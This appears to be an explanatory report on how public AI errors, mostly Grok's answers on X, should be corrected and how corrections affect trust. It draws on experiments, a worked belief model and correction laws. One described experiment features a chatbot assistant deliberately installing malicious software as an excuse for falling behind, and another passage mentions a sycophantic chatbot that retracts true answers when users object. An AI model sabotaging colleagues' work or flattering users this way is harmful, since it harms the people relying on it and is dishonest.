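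Public correction can protect a person's reputation. After Grok misidentified the photograph from Gaza, publicly correcting it could have helped clear the French lawmaker's name with people who had read the accusations against him, which a private report to xAI would not have done.

The company has customers and a reputation to protect, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer private reports. But the prospect of bad publicity may also push it to fix the fault.

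Onlookers may not assign blame consistently. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm resulted, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a person or a corporation. In other studies, people blamed service robots less than the firms using them, but blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers. Onlookers who see Grok corrected might therefore lower their opinion of Grok, of xAI or of both, and a single question about "trust in Grok" wouldn't show which.

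### What correctors risk

Many people protect themselves by not correcting others. *Online Silence* cites a survey in which almost 80% of British social media users had never told someone that news they shared was false or exaggerated. American doctors and nurses said in interviews that fear of harassment and bullying was one obstacle to correcting health misinformation. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024), a paper on volunteer groups that respond to misinformation, mentions the same risks.

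People who correct mistakes may lose credibility too. In *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, Stein and Meyersohn describe research in which people became more sceptical of a journalist who had shown a claim to be false. Readers who liked Grok's answer may be similarly suspicious of someone who says it is wrong, even if the correction is accurate.

Some people avoid confrontation by asking Grok to make the correction. For *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Kevin Caramancion collected 100 replies correcting false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change and mass shootings. Half were in people's own words, and the other half quoted Grok or asked it to assess the claim. He then checked whether anyone personally attacked the corrector within 24 hours.

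Corrections that people made themselves drew at least one attack in 36 of 50 cases (72%), while none of the 50 corrections involving Grok drew any. The rate for people's own corrections ranged from six out of ten on climate change and immigration to nine out of ten on vaccines. With only 50 Grok cases, the true attack rate for those corrections could still be as high as about 6%.

Caramancion's 72% figure covers only corrections that received a reply, so it doesn't mean that most people who correct others will be attacked. In He and colleagues' data, only about 14% of corrections drew any response. If both rates applied to the same corrections, about one in ten would attract an attack.

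The comparison between the two groups is also uneven. The Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than telling someone they are wrong. An insult aimed at Grok didn't count as an attack on the user. People who involve Grok may also be more polite or choose calmer threads. The difference is large enough to justify an experiment that randomly assigns people to correct the same posts with or without Grok.

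This form of protection is least useful when the mistake is Grok's own. If a user asks Grok to check its answer, it may publish the same error again. Quoting another AI might reduce personal attacks in the same way, although Caramancion studied only Grok. An AI used for protection can also call a true post false. The person who brought it into the thread then avoids a quarrel, but onlookers judge the post less accurately.

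### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's mistake. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly social chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how much they believed the statement and chatted a little longer. They then received a correction from a webpage, Drew or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The ratings in the table are on seven-point scales.

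| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Sen and Lee found no sign that any method corrected the error better than the others, since the differences in belief could easily be due to chance. But participants rated Drew as clearly more trustworthy and expert when it had corrected itself. Several said this made Drew seem honest, but one participant in the Dr. Kerry group concluded that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

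The sample was small, and the reported degrees of freedom (2 and 99) imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 people recruited. The estimates are therefore imprecise. For example, the advantage in trustworthiness over the webpage group was 0.83 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.43.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end and there was no group in which Drew's mistake went uncorrected. If people who never learned of the mistake would have given Drew a 6, even the self-correcting Drew lost some trust. The results show only that participants trusted Drew more after self-correction than after the alternatives.

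The participants had also just spent time getting to know the chatbot. Among those Drew corrected, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more. There was no such link in the other two groups. Onlookers who come across a stranger's exchange with Grok have no such relationship with it, so self-correction might affect them less. They may also see Grok concede only after several users have objected, whereas Drew raised the mistake unprompted.

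Some of the trust Drew kept may have been misplaced. One participant took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But a correction in one conversation doesn't normally change what a chatbot tells anyone else. The researchers had also planned Drew's correction, so it was always right. A sycophantic chatbot that withdraws true answers whenever somebody objects could appear just as honest.

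Research on robots suggests that people can respond to real improvement. Sen and Lee cite work in which apologies, explanations and promises didn't fully restore trust after repeated failures. They also cite a study in which people trusted the system more than they had originally once they were shown that it had actually improved.

### The corrections dilemma

News organisations face a similar problem when they publish something false. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed people simulated Twitter feeds containing a false news report. Participants then saw the outlet retract it, a third party question it, both, or neither. The retraction made people's beliefs about the report more accurate than the third party's information did, but it also reduced their trust in the outlet. The study had 2,862 participants, according to a 2023 summary, also titled *The Corrections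 Dilemma*, by News Co/Lab, which took part in the research.

The two experiments used different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Sen and Lee's. Freitag and colleagues compared an outlet that admitted its mistake with one whose mistake nobody had pointed out, while Sen and Lee compared only different ways of revealing a mistake. An organisation may lose trust by admitting an error but still keep more than if somebody else had exposed it first.

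That tempts AI companies to fix mistakes silently. Onlookers who never learn that an answer was false have no new reason to distrust the chatbot, but they also go on believing the answer. If someone else reveals the mistake later, people may also distrust the company for concealing it. Most of Grok's answers reach so few people that any particular mistake is unlikely to be exposed.

The size of the penalty may depend on what people expect of the source. Sen and Lee cite research in which scientists who criticised their own work gained credibility with the public. Readers may see self-criticism as part of a scientist's job but see a news outlet's retraction as a failure to do its job. It isn't clear whether a chatbot is more like the scientist or the news outlet, and the answer could differ between a social companion like Drew and an assistant used to check facts.

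Public correction also seems to affect an author's standing on X. In the study of accounts with displayed notes, other users reposted and replied to an author's later posts less often during the first week after the note. This result was exploratory, and the researchers didn't ask anyone about trust. If the drop reflects distrust, then seeing one correction made onlookers more wary of the author's posts that had no note.

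### Distrust that spreads to other AI systems

A visible mistake may damage trust in an AI more than it would in a person. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer human advice even though an algorithm performs better, and this can happen after they see the algorithm make a mistake.

The distrust can also spread to other AI systems. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, about mistakes in running government welfare programmes. When an AI made a wrong decision, people lowered their opinion of other AI systems doing similar work. They generalised more from an AI's mistake to other AIs than from a person's mistake to other people. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference.

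Manoli and colleagues then tested whether moral judgements spread in the same way. In their first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. The effect on views of other assistants was about as large for humans as for chatbots.

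The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked participants about all AIs or all humans. Sabotage by an AI still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by a person didn't have that effect on their opinion of humans. Participants also judged the individual AI less harshly than the person who did the same thing. So people may blame an individual AI less than they would a person, but blame AIs as a whole more.

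Like onlookers, these participants hadn't used the AI they read about. But deliberate sabotage is very different from misidentifying a video, and people may generalise less from an honest mistake. The welfare experiments are closer to factual error, although a wrong decision about someone's benefits has more serious consequences than most wrong answers on X. Neither set of experiments showed the AI being corrected in a public thread.

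When one chatbot makes a mistake, it is reasonable to trust others somewhat less. Full Fact found that several chatbots often failed on the same item, so if Grok accepted a fake picture, that is some evidence that ChatGPT might too. But chatbots differ widely in reliability. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, the worst chatbot repeated false claims more than five times as often as the best. Someone who distrusts all chatbots equally because of Grok's mistakes would underrate the more reliable ones.

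### Whether losing trust is a harm

A lower trust rating can't show whether people are better or worse off, because that depends on whether losing trust in the AI leads them to ignore bad answers or good ones. Suppose someone answering 100 factual questions alone would get 60 right. They would get 20 fewer right by giving up on an AI that gets 80 right, but ten more by giving up on one that gets only 50 right.

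One reason to welcome lower trust after a correction is that people may have trusted the AI too much before it. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people whom an AI had persuaded of a conspiracy theory came to trust AI more than people for whom it had debunked one. A correction that reverses such a gain removes trust the AI hadn't earned. On this view, the corrections dilemma is a problem for the organisation's reputation but not for its readers, who now have a better idea of how reliable the organisation is.

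Readers could still overreact, partly because of how they come across mistakes. Suppose an onlooker thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, with 5% of its answers wrong, or poor, with 30% wrong, which gives an expected error rate of 17.5%. If the onlooker checks one random answer and finds it wrong, the chance that the assistant is poor rises to about 86% and the expected error rate to about 26%, so trust should fall quite sharply.

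Suppose the onlooker instead sees a widely shared screenshot of a mistake. Even a good assistant that answers thousands of questions a day will make some mistakes that people can share, and people seldom share its correct answers. The screenshot is therefore almost no evidence of whether the assistant is good or poor, and it should not sharply reduce the onlooker's trust. An onlooker who happens to see a correction in a thread is somewhere between these two cases.

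Public correction can also be unfair to companies that admit their mistakes. If people judge AI systems by the corrections they see, such a company may look less reliable than one that makes just as many mistakes but fixes them silently. Users would then have a misleading reason to switch to the less open company. They could avoid this if they knew how many mistakes each system made, but there is no public count of errors in Grok's answers.

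To judge whether people overreact when they lose trust in an AI, researchers need to know how accurate the AI is and measure how people use its later answers. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* provides a suitable method. Its 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this 160 times, and on average they moved about seven percentage points towards the recommendation. Because the researchers knew each person's age, they could calculate whether following the AI had made a participant more accurate.

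A new version could begin by showing participants somebody else's exchange with the AI. One group would see a mistake and a public correction. A second group would see the same mistake without the correction, as onlookers do after a private report, and a third would see no mistake. The first group's final estimates should be more accurate than the second's if the public correction produced healthy caution, but less accurate if it produced so much distrust that participants rejected good recommendations along with bad ones. Adding a second, more reliable AI would show whether distrust of the first had spread to it.

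The original experiment also told about half the participants how accurate the AI was. Combining that with public correction would give an especially clear test of whether people react only to the evidence about the AI's reliability. Someone who already knows its overall accuracy learns little more about it from a single mistake, so if seeing that mistake still made such people rely on the AI much less, they would be reacting to something else as well.

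## How should an AI mistake made in public be corrected?

If many people have read an AI's false answer, its maker should usually correct it where it appeared, stop the AI from repeating it, and notify the people who read it. Many will have read the answer before it was corrected, so a correction posted only in the thread does little to help them. No AI company appears to notify everyone who read a false answer, and few rules require anything close to that. A quieter correction is better when the answer had very few readers or accused a private person of something.

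### A worked example

Suppose Grok misidentifies the city in a video, and its answer reaches an unusually large audience. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Readers of the false answer | 100,000 |
| b | Share who would believe it without a correction | 0.3 |
| s | Share who arrive after the correction appears | 0.4 |
| n | Share of those later readers who notice the correction | 0.5 |
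| d | Proportional fall in belief among those who notice it | 0.3 |

False beliefs left = V × b × (1 − s × n × d)

Without a correction, 30,000 people would believe the wrong answer. Of the 40,000 who arrive after the correction appears, 20,000 notice it. About 6,000 of these would have believed the answer, and the correction changes the minds of 30% of them, or 1,800 people. That leaves 28,200 people who believe the wrong answer.

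Of the 60,000 earlier readers, 18,000 believe the mistake. If 80% of the earlier readers read a follow-up notice, and the notice works as well as the first correction, it removes another 4,320 false beliefs.

Silently fixing Grok doesn't correct the false beliefs people already hold. But if Grok would otherwise have given the same false answer to 50,000 new readers, the fix prevents 15,000 more false beliefs. Putting a correction under each new answer instead of fixing Grok would prevent only 2,250, even if every correction appeared immediately.

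The next table shows what happens when one or more inputs change.

| Change | False beliefs left |
|---|---|
| None | 28,200 |
| Half as many people read the answer | 14,100 |
| Half as many readers believe it | 14,100 |
| s, n or d doubles | 26,400 |
| s, n and d all double | 15,600 |
| Earlier readers also get a follow-up notice | 23,880 |

The number of readers and the share who believe the answer matter most, so preventing or stopping an error achieves more than correcting it. Once people have read the error, doubling any one of the other three inputs has the same modest effect, but improving all three achieves much more because the formula multiplies them.

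In the 2023 study of X, 41% of views came after the average note was displayed, which is close to s. The value of d is much less certain. A stranger's short reply lowered belief by about 1% in one British sample, while a news outlet's retraction lowered it by about 70% in an experiment described below. The correction in the example would remove 60 false beliefs at 1% and 4,200 at 70%. The formula also ignores any fading of the correction's effect, so the long-term benefit may be smaller.

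### Attaching the correction to the error

A correction works best if people don't have to look for it. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested corrections in a simulated Facebook feed where participants could read or ignore any post. George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* (2022), a summary of their published paper, reports that corrections made both liberals' and conservatives' beliefs more accurate. In the first experiment, each correction appeared above a copy of the false story. The feed didn't reproduce the influence of friends, who might make a real correction more or less persuasive.

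A correction under one post doesn't reach people who see the same claim elsewhere. During the pandemic, Facebook used software to find duplicates of stories that fact-checkers had debunked. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Rosen (2020) says that about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, or roughly 10,000 posts per article.

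A chatbot's repeated mistakes are harder to match because the wording changes. But all of Grok's public answers on X come from one account, so xAI could search them for the same false claim and post a correction under each answer that repeats it. These corrections would be especially useful when Grok has called a true post false, since X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

### Should the original stay visible?

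Deleting a false answer protects later readers better than putting a correction beneath it. In the example, if xAI deleted the answer at the time the correction would have appeared, the 40,000 later readers would never see it. Deletion would prevent 12,000 false beliefs, while the correction would prevent 1,800.

But deletion also removes the place where earlier readers might have learned that the answer was wrong, and makes the decision harder to check. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. If Facebook had labelled the posts instead, it could have reworded the label, and readers could have seen what the dispute was about.

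A compromise is to hide the false answer behind the correction. In Porter and Wood's second experiment, the correction appeared above a blurred copy of the story and still reduced false belief. It's unclear from the university's summary whether blurring made the correction more or less effective. Rosen reports that 95% of the time, people who saw Facebook's warning labels did not view the post. He doesn't say how many would have viewed it without a label, so we can't tell how much difference the labels made.

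An AI's maker could do something similar by replacing the answer with a short correction that links to the original. In the Tehran case, the maker could write that Grok had wrongly placed the video in Los Angeles and that it actually showed Tehran. New readers would see the right location first, and returning readers would learn that the answer had changed.

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets the government order either a correction or the blocking of a post. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 correction directions, which don't require the person to remove or edit the false post. It lists no disabling directions, which would make a platform block access to the post. However, the government has blocked content in other ways, through eight orders against online locations such as websites.

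### Telling people who have already read it

Since 21 February 2023, X has notified people who engaged with a post that later displays a note, according to Social Media Today (2023). It has since expanded the system to cover even its most viewed posts, according to a later article there. Authors can learn about a note much sooner than these readers because X alerts them after six hours instead of 24, according to Engadget.

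Meta promises only to notify "some people" who engaged with a post before it received a note, including people who reposted it, commented on it or asked for a note.

Neither company promises to notify people who only read the post, which greatly limits what the notices can achieve. In the 2023 study of X, likes, reposts and replies together came to less than 1% of views on the average post with a displayed note. If a notice went to only 1% of the earlier readers in the worked example, it would remove about 43 false beliefs instead of 4,320. People who engage with a post may be more likely to believe it, but even if they all believed it, the notice would remove only 144.

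The median Grok answer gets no likes, reposts or replies, so X's notices would reach nobody even if the answer displayed a note. X counts how often posts appear on people's screens, so it may already have the data to notify a much larger share of readers.

Before the pandemic, Facebook didn't typically tell people that they had engaged with debunked content, except for Russian disinformation, according to Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020). In April 2020, it announced that it would show messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed. The messages directed them to a list of myths that the World Health Organization had debunked. By then, Facebook had removed hundreds of thousands of items, whereas it had labelled 40 million posts in March alone.

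Facebook redesigned the messages in December 2020 after researching what people found helpful. The new version included a thumbnail of the removed post, details of where the person had seen it and how they had engaged with it, and an explanation of why the claim was false. Rosen gives no figures on whether either version changed beliefs. The newer design is probably a better model for correcting AI mistakes, because someone who asked Grok several questions last week may not know which answer a general warning refers to.

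Experimental evidence suggests that a later correction can work. Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020) describes a study that the campaign group commissioned from Porter and Wood. In it, 2,000 Americans viewed a simulated Facebook feed with up to five false posts and three harmless ones. They then viewed a second feed, which contained more harmless posts and corrections to some, all or none of the false posts they had seen. Afterward, they judged whether each claim was true.

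On average, belief was 49.4% lower among people who had seen both the false post and its correction than among those who had seen only the false post. The reduction ranged from 42% for a claim about 5G towers to 61.5% for an invented quotation from Donald Trump. In the worked example, a follow-up notice would remove about 7,100 false beliefs instead of 4,320 if it had this average effect.

Real notices might work less well than the ones tested. Participants saw the corrections soon after the false posts and in a very short feed, whereas someone notified about last week's post would see the notice among everything else on their phone. However, people might trust real notices more. When Avaaz tested its designs, more than half of respondents said they didn't believe the corrections because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any.

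### A correction from the AI's own account

A retraction experiment involving News Co/Lab suggests that a correction works best when it comes from the source of the error. Participants saw a simulated tweet in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. After answering some questions, they saw a second set of tweets.

| What the second set contained | Share who rated the claim somewhat or very accurate |
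|---|---|
| No correction | 63.3% |
| Another user's doubts about the report | 53.2% |
| The CBC's retraction | 19.0% |

The CBC's retraction reduced belief by about 70%, compared with 16% for the other user's doubts. The CBC clearly admitted that its reporting had been inadequate, while the other user only questioned an unreliable source, so part of the difference may come from the content of the messages rather than from who sent them.

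Adding the other user's message also made the retraction less effective. The retraction alone made beliefs 0.86 points more accurate on a four-point scale, but the two messages together improved them by only 0.57 or 0.68 points, depending on which came first. Users who see an AI account retract an answer may therefore do better not to add vague criticism.

Trust in the CBC fell slightly after the retraction, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. A chatbot's maker might see a similar drop, although users in a small experiment trusted a chatbot more when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it.

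An AI account may retract a correct answer because a user objects, so its maker should check the facts before the account posts a formal correction. The correction should clearly state what was wrong, what is true, and whether the maker has fixed the underlying problem. It should appear under the original answer, even if the user who asked has left the conversation.

### Apple's news alerts and Google's search summaries

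In December 2024 some iPhone users received an alert, written by Apple's AI, with the false news that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The alert summarised BBC news and appeared to come from the BBC's app, so readers could easily have blamed the BBC for the mistake.

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple didn't respond to the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised an update that would make the AI's role clearer. Critics said this wasn't enough, and other mistakes came to light, including one in a summary of Washington Post content. Apple then suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

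That stopped new errors in those alerts, but the BBC's report mentions no message to people who had received the false ones. Some probably learned the truth from news coverage. Apple could have sent a correction to everyone using the feature, but many of them had never seen the false alerts. Notifying only those who had would have required a record of which phones had shown them, and the BBC doesn't say whether Apple kept one.

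Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, caused a potentially more dangerous problem. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading normal ranges for liver tests. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* explains that the ranges didn't account for factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, and that some differed substantially from accepted guidance. Someone with serious liver disease might have thought their results were normal and delayed seeking care.

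Google removed its AI summaries for at least two searches about liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) describes the removal as quiet. A spokesperson said the company doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Google isn't known to have told earlier readers that the summaries were misleading.

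Those readers needed a notice more than most people who see a wrong answer on X, because the false reassurance could still affect their decisions months later. But a message about liver tests could reveal a private health concern to someone else using the same device. Google could reduce this risk by showing the correction only after the user signs in, or by showing it above the results when anyone searches for something similar. A notice above the results would reach fewer of the people who saw the mistake, but it wouldn't require Google to use anyone's search history.

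### When a quieter correction is better

If almost nobody saw an error, publicising the correction can mislead more people than the error did. Suppose 44 people read a Grok answer and 30% of them, about 13 people, believe its false claim. A popular account then posts a screenshot of the answer with a correction, and 10,000 new people see it. If only 1% of them remember the claim and forget the correction, the post misleads 100 people. Even if it also corrected all 13 people who believed the original answer, the result would be worse than saying nothing.

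A reply beneath the original answer is much less risky because most people who see it have already read the answer. If few people saw the mistake, it is usually best to report it privately and, at most, post a brief correction in the same thread.

Publicizing a correction can spread a false accusation, so the person accused should normally decide whether to do it. A follow-up notice is particularly useful here because it can reach everyone who saw the accusation and no one else.

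But private complaints don't always work. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews that he says falsely described him as a criminal serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told the company about them. The court has not ruled on whether his allegations are true. A person in this position may reasonably decide to complain publicly despite the drawbacks.

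A public correction can also do harm when people who know that a claim is false behave much like those who believe it. In early 2020 a false rumour spread in Japan that toilet paper would run out. Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, studied tweets about it from 21 February to 10 March. Among the most widely shared, they found eight that spread the rumour, retweeted by 712 users, and 229 that denied it, retweeted by 332,881.

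The researchers used the followers of these accounts to estimate how many people might have seen each kind of tweet, then compared the daily audiences with sales at 1,200 supermarkets. In their model, each person who saw only the rumour had a much larger effect on sales than each person who saw only a correction. But about 360 times as many people saw only corrections, so corrections accounted for more of the extra buying in the model. Corrections may have increased buying because people who knew there was no shortage still expected others to empty the shelves.

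The researchers then simulated what would have happened if fewer people had shared the corrections. Higher numbers in the table mean more extra buying over the whole period.

| Who retweets the corrections | Total sales index |
|---|---|
| As many users as in reality | 15.93 |
| Only users who have seen the rumour | 11.23 |
| Nobody | 9.19 |

Iizuka and colleagues report that the rule in the second row would reduce extra buying by 40.4%. That figure compares the simulation with actual sales, which had a total index of 18.85. Compared with the simulation's own baseline of 15.93, the reduction is about 30%.

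The result depends on how readily people share the rumour. In the real data, 0.186% of people who saw only the rumour retweeted it. When the researchers raised this rate to 3% or more, spreading corrections more widely reduced extra buying.

The study covers only 19 days of a single event, and it can't establish that the corrections caused people to buy more. Empty shelves and television coverage may each have affected both the purchases and the tweets denying a shortage. The audience figures are also rough. They add up to about 122 million, but the researchers identified only 97 million accounts, so the total probably counts some people more than once.

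This risk is greatest when the harm depends on what people expect others to do. If a chatbot falsely said that a bank was about to fail, a widely publicised denial might make some customers nervous enough to withdraw their money. A follow-up notice would mostly reach people who had already seen the false claim. Correcting a mistake about where a video was filmed doesn't carry the same risk.

### Public correction logs

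A correction log is a public list of a publisher's mistakes and what it did about them. X publishes the data and algorithm code behind Community Notes, so outsiders can study how the system handles errors. Meta lists notes that contributors have rated helpful. No AI company appears to publish a similar log of its chatbot's individual false answers.

A useful log would include the false claim, the correct information, and the dates of the answer and its correction. It would also include how many people saw the answer and how many received a correction. Entries about private individuals could omit their names and include only a general description of the accusation.

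Few onlookers would read such a log. If 1% of the readers in the worked example looked up the answer, and the log entry was as persuasive as a correction in the thread, the log would remove only 90 false beliefs. Researchers and journalists would benefit more, because they could check whether errors had returned or compare companies that used the same reporting rules.

The European Union's *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) asks platforms that label posts using fact-checks to report views of the fact-checks as a proportion of views of the original posts. A similar measure would be helpful for each entry. In the worked example, 20,000 people notice the attached correction, which is 20% of the number who read the error. The follow-up notice reaches another 48,000 people and raises the figure to 68%.

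### Do companies have to tell past readers?

No law appears to require AI companies that discover a false answer to notify everyone who read it. Singapore's rule comes closest, but it applies only when the government issues an order. Under the section of POFMA reproduced in LawPlayer's *Targeted Correction Direction*, the government can order a platform to show a correction to anyone in Singapore who views a false statement from a specified time onwards. It can also order certain designated platforms to send the correction to users they know had already viewed the statement.

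Singapore's government had issued 39 targeted correction directions by July 2026, one of which it later cancelled. The official count doesn't show how many of them required notifying earlier readers. Digital Policy Alert describes a June 2024 case in which TikTok had to send a correction to all users in Singapore who had accessed a post by the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party. The case also shows the danger that a government can use this power against its political opponents. Avaaz wants independent fact-checkers, rather than governments, to decide what is false.

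The EU's code is weaker and applies only to companies that sign up to the relevant commitments. It mentions notices to people who previously shared a post that fact-checkers have rated, but only as one of several ways to inform users. For people who interacted with content that a platform later acted against, signatories commit only to researching and testing notices. The GDPR's duty to tell recipients about corrected personal data may not extend to a chatbot's other users.

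Courts are beginning to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems write. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a case in which Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, and Google said it would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, Tech Times, 2026). Two German courts now take this view, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). Liability gives a company a strong reason to stop repeating a false claim, but it doesn't in itself require the company to inform people who have already read the claim.

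Avaaz proposes that platforms have a general duty to correct a post once independent fact-checkers have found it false or misleading and a significant number of people, such as 10,000, have viewed it. The platform would have to notify every user who saw the post and show them a correction at least as prominent as the original.

That threshold would exclude almost all of Grok's mistakes if it were applied to each AI answer separately. It would work better if it were applied to the total number of people who had seen the same false claim in any of the chatbot's answers. About 230 answers with 44 readers each would then trigger the duty.
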